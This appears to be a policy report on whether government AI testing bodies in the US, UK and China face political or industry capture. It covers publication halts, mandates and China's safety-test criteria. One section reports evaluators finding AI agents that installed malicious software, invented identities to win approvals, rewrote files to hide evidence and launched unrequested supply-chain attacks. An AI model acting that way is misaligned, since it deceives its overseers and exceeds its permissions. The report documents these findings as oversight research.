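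The evaluation also included a political measure, which found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A later assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, included a chart of what NIST calls a "CCP alignment score" alongside benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics.

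To produce a political score, evaluators must choose a list of narratives, judge each one false or misleading, and set a rule for when an answer repeats one. A ratio of four to one could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%, which would justify very different levels of concern. The direction of the finding is plausible, since Chinese developers work under state rules on political content. But the Action Plan called for a test of Chinese government talking points without calling for an equivalent test of how readily models repeat Washington's.

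Still, the criterion came from a published instruction by an elected administration, and the centre visibly followed it. Calling it political capture would require evidence that the measure served a purpose outside the mandate or that someone manipulated the scoring. The narrower problem is that a reader who sees a political score beside a jailbreak rate may give both the same technical authority, although the political score depends much more on the choice of narratives.

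Measures of ability leave less room for this. The centre puts models on a common scale on which a gap of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it solves that task about 9% of the time. Other teams can run many of the same tasks and look for errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models on the centre's combined measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* adds that the centre found it to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed.

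The assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was similarly mixed. In July 2026 NIST reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models. It also found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A centre producing only material against Chinese competitors would have had little reason to publish that finding. NIST also acknowledged that people who run a downloadable model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, so a low jailbreak rate offers little protection against a determined user. The same limit applies to the DeepSeek figures.

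NDTV complains that the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models. That seems too harsh for its evaluations of Chinese models, because the DeepSeek evaluation has a section on methods and the GLM-5.2 assessment has technical appendices. When officials considered restricting Chinese models in July, David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, argued that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a duopoly trying to eliminate open competitors. His argument resembles Stigler's account of industries that want protection from rivals. Unfavourable reports could help to justify such protection, but neither the reports nor Sacks's argument shows that American developers influenced the tests.

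### The halt to public reports

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026. About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The paper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing and coordination with other agencies continued internally. In the statement the paper quoted, the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not address the halt.

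The same sources said that White House officials had earlier instructed the centre to take down its May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Transformer also noticed that the Commerce Department had removed details of the centre's agreements with the companies from its website without explanation.

The halt in publishing was either partial or temporary. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on NIST's website on 17 July 2026, more than a month after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted Chinese models. They may instead have relaxed the instruction and later tightened it again, since the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. DualChem appeared in October, but Scale published it.

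If the exception was for Chinese models, the published results could mislead the public even if all of them were accurate. Suppose the centre tests five American and five Chinese models and finds a serious weakness in two of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers learn of two weak Chinese models and no weak American ones. One July report is too little to establish that the centre has such a policy. A list of the assessments it completed but did not publish would be much better evidence.

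The Associated Press says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but does not name the members who asked. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about a different subject, how it decided to limit access to American models. In June the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The senators called the process a black box and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

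The centre seems to have had little influence on those decisions. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings, so an interested party has less need to skew an evaluation because it can ignore the result.

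### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The June order also asked agencies to design a system for testing new models before release. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out using this system to impose licences or mandatory approval. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

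The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. This is evidence that the largest developers did not write the rules, though they may have influenced them in earlier conversations. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret.

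By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the suit and the group's concern that secrecy might hide manipulation or corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September. However, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office wrote to the group in the autumn, declining to produce key documents.

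The secrecy of the framework may matter more than the loss of a few reports. A report gives one result, but a framework can determine which models qualify for testing, which agencies test them and what happens after a bad result. Whoever wrote it may hold framework authority over every evaluation under it. If officials later clear a dangerous model, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the evaluators missed the danger, applied a lenient criterion or gave a warning that someone overruled.

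CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, says the centre has a role in this framework. Its role is less clear in a second programme, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July and which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department and Homeland Security but not the centre. The centre might contribute through Commerce, its parent department, but the omission suggests that the White House didn't regard it as a leading participant, although finding and fixing vulnerabilities is close to its expertise.

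In July, NIST announced an evaluation platform separate from the centre, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's evaluation capacity may therefore grow even if the centre weakens.

### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump gave it the job of keeping America ahead in AI and dealing with companies, consumers and public interest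 groups.

Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Reuters summary carried by CNA attributed this to a White House official, who said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost his post, and before the halt in June.

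The Associated Press described a similar arrangement on 8 November, saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The October report came partly from serving officials, which makes it more credible that the centre is moving somewhat closer to the White House, but neither account shows that anyone at the White House has asked for a change to a test or a result.

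Under an informal reporting arrangement, the Commerce Department remains officially responsible while somebody else may be giving the instructions. A formal transfer would normally leave a document naming the new supervisor and the matters on which staff must consult. Without one, if a report fails to appear, it is hard to establish who stopped it, or whether its authors held it back because they guessed it would be unwelcome.

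There are sound reasons to involve security officials and keep some of the work secret. Models that can find flaws in important software interest attackers as well as defenders, and the intelligence agencies have classified information about those attackers. But these reasons better justify removing dangerous details from a report than withholding all of it, and they do little to explain why nobody can read the framework's general rules.

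Closeness to the president could also strengthen the centre. It has little money, no legal power and, according to Transformer, not much influence over important decisions. Some people told the Associated Press that this closeness might bring it prominence and perhaps more funding. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he discusses having outside auditors report to company boards, while officials would keep the power to check and enforce compliance. A centre with direct access to the White House might be well placed to do that checking.

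Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief frames model safety as a matter of national security and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The testing centre's mandate had dropped discrimination and privacy in 2025, well before the force existed. With security officials in charge, fewer people are likely to restore them.

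### Evidence of capture

No statute defines the centre's purpose, so it has to come from the mandate, which elected administrations have rewritten in public. Under Carpenter and Moss's approach, the 2025 changes look more like policy than capture, even if the government was wrong to drop discrimination and privacy. The mandate also never clearly promised the public a report on every American model. A halt to such reports is a loss to the public, but it is harder to call a departure from the centre's stated purpose than if a law required publication.

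The centre's core task under its second name was to find out whether advanced models endanger national security. Political capture would mean steering that work towards some other end, such as protecting a favoured company, punishing a disfavoured one or sparing the president embarrassment. Burns's removal is the most suggestive evidence of capture, because the reported reason was his connection with a company in a dispute with the administration. It shows that the White House was willing to act on appointments, but not that the centre treated Anthropic's models, or anyone else's, differently as a result.

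The evidence suggests that publication practice changed and, if the Journal's sources are right, shows who ordered the change. The purpose of the order is less certain. It appeared to strengthen officials who wanted security to count for more in evaluation, which fits both a sincere concern about dangerous models and a struggle between agencies for control. The official explanation would be easier to accept if the halt had ended when the framework was ready in August. The November report that publication had stopped weakens that explanation, unless there was a new, undisclosed security reason.

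Critics also told the Associated Press they feared the White House might mute findings to please the technology industry. But OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving the centre's power, and in June it publicly asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have acted partly out of self-interest, since a civilian office that tests by agreement is probably easier for a developer to deal with than security agencies that may delay a release. Even so, its support for the centre is poor evidence that developers wanted the centre silenced.

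Nobody has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered, or a completed report on an American model that officials suppressed for an improper reason. The public evidence does show that the government could do either, since it can remove a director within days, stop publication and redirect senior staff without changing any law. To find out whether it has, investigators would need drafts to compare with final reports, the list of unpublished assessments, or testimony from staff about instructions they received.

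Congress may soon be better placed to ask for these. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by the incoming leaders to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties with industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. This would stop a future commerce secretary from abolishing it, but a director could still lose the job in four days unless the law also limited dismissal, and the centre could still stop publishing reports unless the law required it to continue.

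A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make testing compulsory and give the main role to the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, instead of the centre. Developers would have to submit certain models to the agency before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill would give evaluators legal force that the centre has never had, but would place them in an agency that works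 mostly in secret.

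## The United Kingdom: a state institute that depends on voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same job as the American centre, but it has more money and was still publishing results on American models in the autumn of 2026. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes testing as a first step that would later inform a regulatory framework. No such framework for advanced AI has followed. The institute can't require a developer to hand over a model, and it can't stop or delay a release.

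### Money, staff and ministers

The institute runs on public money rather than developers' fees. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its government funding in 2025 at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May, gives a total of £360 million in government backing. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Despite this public funding, the institute might still lose access to a developer's next model after a harsh report.

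Some of the AI Security Institute's staff used to work for the companies they examine. The Indian Express reports roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Mint reports more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut. An older institute page, written when it had just over 30 technical staff, advertised senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of these sources gives the share of senior staff who came from developers, which would be the most useful figure for judging the institute's composition.

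Hiring such people makes sense because those who have built a large model know better where to look for its weaknesses. CEPA, a Washington think tank whose article on the institute is by a Google Public Policy Fellow, thinks that recruiting from DeepMind and other leading companies helped build trust with them. The same trust could make a tester slower to doubt what a former colleague says. Staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. These protect companies' secrets but make it hard for outsiders to learn whether anyone has softened a report.

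The institute belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions are now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This puts the institute much closer to the head of government.

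Burnham has made use of this. At the end of November he asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. The letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) appeared on the government's website under the name of the Prime Minister's Office. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham wants to use that presidency to reach an agreement on AI safety, so he has a political reason to welcome alarming findings. There is no sign that anyone altered the letter to suit him, and publication lets other experts dispute it. But he asked for its release, and could presumably have kept it private.

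### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, working with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child abuse.

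Kyle called this the logical next step and said the institute's work wouldn't change. He argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe, and that a clearer focus would protect them from people who would turn AI against the country's institutions and democratic values. The department also expected public confidence in AI to help the economy grow.

He was partly right that the work would stay the same. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, lists four priorities: misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks; effects on society; systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. Bias is not among them, and the team studying effects on society had already begun to look at criminal misuse. After the change, the institute kept studying how chatbots persuade people, and the journal *Science*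 published the results. The announcement may have affected what the institute could take up later more than the work it was already doing.

It nevertheless settled which harms a British state evaluator would look for. Suppose a bank uses a model that turns down qualified loan applicants from one ethnic group. The institute could accurately report that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks and never discover how it treats loan applicants. Other regulators could take up the case, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that many lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal properly with algorithmic bias.

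The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, had argued for a broader view nine months before Kyle's speech. Its *Safety first?* (2024) defines AI safety as protection from the whole range of harms that AI causes, and finds existing tests particularly poor at detecting effects on minority groups. If this is right, the government told its best-funded testers to leave alone one of the areas where testing most needed improvement. The argument for doing so is that a state institute should work where it has an advantage. In its 2024 account, the UK institute had already given this as a reason for concentrating on national security, where government has expertise that few others can match, and for avoiding work that others were doing.

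An elected government made the change openly, as another did when it gave the American centre a new mandate a few months later, so the change looks more like policy than capture. But on the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was seeking economic help from a company whose models its institute tested. There is no evidence that the agreement affected a test, but it gave ministers a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

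### Access by agreement

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the institute test their latest models before release. By May 2024, three of the four had failed to give the institute the access it asked for, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which relied on press reports. Even when a company agreed, the testers could usually only send prompts to the model through a commercial interface, and could not see the training data. The version they tested could also differ from the one later released to the public.

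Access improved after that. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes joint work in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems. CEPA lists the British institute's agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and says it has evaluated more than 30 advanced models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

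These accounts describe the agreements as voluntary and say they give access before release. They don't specify who may edit or delay a report, what the institute can do if a developer changes its mind, or how long the testers get. In *Early lessons*, the institute says that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The most thorough work, with specialists attacking the model and perhaps a trial on human volunteers, can take several weeks. A developer can therefore rule out the most thorough testing without refusing access, by offering only ten days.

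The institute has also expanded a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, has taken company money alongside public money and announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. Giving to a research fund is less troubling than paying for one's own evaluation, because the money doesn't buy a verdict on a particular model. But a donor that helped choose the projects could steer researchers away from awkward questions, and an institute that relied on the donation might hesitate to offend the donor.

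The Ada Lovelace Institute also spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation in companies, universities and civil society, and to safety experts in fields such as medicines, about evaluation under voluntary arrangements. Many of the evaluators said that current practice suits companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial incentives lead large companies to test mainly how well a model performs and whether it might embarrass them, even when other dangers would matter more to society.

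The full study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), adds that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company have limited access to its models, which gives anyone who wants to stay in the field a reason to be agreeable. However, the interviews cover evaluation as a whole, so they can't show that the UK's state institute changed a test to suit a developer. They also date from that institute's first months, before much of its access improved. But *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report of November 2026, concludes that voluntary cooperation still doesn't guarantee access to new models.

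### A request from Washington

In 2026 it became clear that the institute's access also depended on the US government. In June, an American order cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by suspending access for everyone. In July, academics and a Commons committee both warned that Britain might not be able to count on access even from its allies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

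In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an unnamed American official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the report.

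The effect was limited. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the other reports name only one withheld model, Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan also said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be realistic about how permanent such an arrangement is.

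If the White House can keep British testers from seeing a model in time, it doesn't need to dispute or suppress their findings. Patching American systems before sharing a dangerous tool is a legitimate aim, and a short delay would do little harm, but a long one would leave the institute reporting on models that the public already had.

### Unwelcome findings in 2026

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes how Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the other models that made such attempts.

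The institute followed this on 28 September with results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other systems rely on.

An institute controlled by OpenAI or Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published these figures with the models' names attached, so the figures are good evidence against strong capture, at least in computer security. They are weaker evidence against partial capture, because a partly captured institute could still do a great deal of honest work.

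Developers don't always mind a finding of danger, either. Anthropic had already said it was holding Mythos back because of what the model could do to computer networks. When the institute confirmed in April that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure, it also confirmed that Anthropic had built a remarkable model. The later results are harder to use as advertising, because they suggest that developers may not be able to control what their models do. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own incidents that summer, so the institute was adding to bad news that was already partly public.

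How the institute handles sensitive results can also spare a company embarrassment. In May its testers let The New York Times watch them get a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax. The paper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, so readers did not learn which company had made it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before release. Telling the developer first is sensible when publication could help an attacker, but it also means the public hears about a problem after the company can say it has fixed it.

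The evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish the institute for the August report is poor, though the order of events in the late summer might suggest it. Anthropic gave the model to nobody outside the United States, and the American official described the review as a policy for every new frontier model. By October, after the Astra results had come out, the institute again had access to major American models, so publishing bad news had not ended its relations with the industry. It is much harder to establish whether its staff ever leave something out to protect those relations, because such an omission would leave no trace.

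### Whether to put the institute in statute

Campaigners and parliamentary committees want legislation, but they disagree about whether the institute should become the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to have the authority to set and enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised it a statutory basis. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the institute and other regulators to have the power to demand models and training data and block unsafe releases. It put the usual cost of an effective safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, well above the institute's present budget, and suggested that an industry levy might help pay for it. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel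 access and set conditions for release.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the committee was responding to the scale and seriousness of AI's threats to human rights. Human rights are a broader concern than national security, and a regulator with human rights in its mandate could examine discrimination and free expression, which the institute set aside in 2025.

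Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to obtain models and no definition of acceptable risk. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the committee's remedy. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. At present developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, so the institute can design an excellent test without having any say in what counts as a pass.

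The main worry about a law is that it could reduce the cooperation the institute already gets from developers. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that freedom to operate was one reason for its success. Legal powers bring formal notices, deadlines and appeals, which might prevent the institute from publishing in six days. A developer might also supply only what the law required, when its engineers would otherwise have explained how the system works. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute would reduce this problem but not remove it, because developers would know that anything they showed the institute could become evidence.

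The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison with medicines suggests that regulators can compel companies and still cooperate with them. Drug companies help regulators work out how trials should measure a drug's effects, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. A law could likewise guarantee a minimum level of access and leave closer technical work to voluntary agreement.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the Business Committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms outside Britain's reach develop most of the advanced models. Britain could make access a condition of selling to its nearly 70 million people, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, but this works only for models that developers want to sell there. It would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone outside the United States. If the US government had told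 an American company to withhold a model that the British government demanded, the company would probably have withheld it.

A statute could do more to strengthen the institute's independence from British ministers, which is within Parliament's control. Like a law for the American centre, it would need to include limits on dismissing the director and a duty to publish, neither of which requires any developer's consent.

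Narayan said in August that he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, but did not want to obsess over the mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. In October he promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. At the end of November, Burnham warned that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but they remained free to decline.

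## China: safety tests whose criteria the state writes

China requires a safety assessment for any generative AI service offered to the public, whereas Britain's institute can test a model only with the developer's consent. China's regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content and is as much a Communist Party body as a state one. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes it as the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff now chairs. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, oversees the criteria that companies must meet.

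### From self-assessment to registration

The duty comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI of 2023. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase wide enough to take in most chatbots that anybody can use. Registration has four steps:

1. The company compiles banks of test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords that point to forbidden content.
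2. It assesses its training data, model and safeguards against TC260's criteria, or hires an outside agency to do so. If it does the work itself, senior managers have to sign the report, including the company's legal representative.
3. It files the report with the CAC's provincial office, along with the keywords, the question banks and its rules for labelling data.
4. The provincial office reviews the file, and then the national CAC reviews it again.

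Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor whose guide describes the last two steps, estimates that the whole process takes three to six months. The process is simpler for a company that builds an app on someone else's registered model, because only the provincial office reviews the app. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed the full process and 598 apps the simpler one, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025) report in the Chambers guide that only 105 registrations had been made through the simpler process by the end of 2024.

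Scholars disagree about how much the officials' review matters, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments with a local office. If so, the company's own report is often the deciding test. Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like a licence, which would make the report only the start of a negotiation with officials who can refuse approval. The published criteria don't include the questions officials ask when they test a model themselves.

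Companies choose the testing agencies they hire, so an agency could attract business by being lenient, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The CAC's review could work like the Indian rechecks, but only if officials rerun some of the tests instead of just reading the file. There is no public record of how often they rerun tests.

### The criteria and the pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the current criteria. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Most of its numbers come from its forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Wang and colleagues note that the authorities refer to such standards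 when they interpret and enforce the rules.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
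| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The core socialist values are the Party's official list of twelve values, including prosperity, patriotism and the rule of law. The category of offences named after them includes plainly political ones and others, such as promoting terrorism, that most governments would also want a chatbot to avoid.

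The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then do the same with software. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The other contains questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

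Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these invented results. Human reviewers find a risk in 62 of 1,000 answers, so 93.8% are acceptable, and the software check finds 92% acceptable. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. Those results all pass, but it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, and so it fails the output test. The engineers adjust it to refuse less often and test again. Now it refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, or 4%, but only 282 of those it should refuse, or 94%, so it fails for refusing too few. To pass, a model has to distinguish acceptable questions about Chinese history from unacceptable ones rather than refuse them all.

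Because the 90% pass mark applies to an average, a model can pass despite a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 20 on endangering somebody's health, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point, and the invented chatbot could have done so and still reached 93.8%. The average can also hide political failures, but political and discriminatory content, the first two groups in the table, faces a second test with a stricter pass mark. That test uses a bank of questions the model should refuse, which must cover those two groups but need not cover the other three.

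A failed test doesn't necessarily end an application. Under the 2024 document, a company that didn't meet a provision could report this, explain why, and either show that another measure was as safe or say how it planned to comply. The 2025 standard puts the 90% mark in its main text but moves the question counts and refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference", and the CAC decides how strictly to apply them.

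### Who wrote the standard

The 2025 standard lists 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies. These include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all of which have models that must pass the tests. Eight are universities, and the rest are state bodies, laboratories and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list includes the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT, a cybersecurity body under the CAC, but no ministry under its own name.

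Such a list does not show who proposed a clause or who lost an argument. In AntTech's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security*, the payments company Ant Group claims a key role in the 2024 document, but a company's publicity is weak evidence of its influence. Comparing the 2024 document with the 2025 standard is more useful. The 2024 document required companies to assess the security of their chip supply and called for measures such as suspending users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The main clauses of the 2025 standard omit the chip assessment and let each company choose the number of warnings.

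Those changes suit the companies, as does moving the refusal rates to an appendix, but other changes don't. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, notes that the final standard says much more than an earlier draft about keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, though the center doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, there is some evidence of a shift but none showing who caused it. TC260 tied its forbidden content to existing rules on online information, so the companies probably had little say over the political categories and more over how to measure them.

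Chinese companies have also helped to write rules for use abroad. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the union's standards as policy, so a company that sells cameras can help to set the standards for camera systems in countries whose governments had no part in the drafting. Members of a standards body are supposed to propose text, so this falls short of capture, but it does show that the standards depend heavily on who takes part.

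### A safety association without a testing mandate

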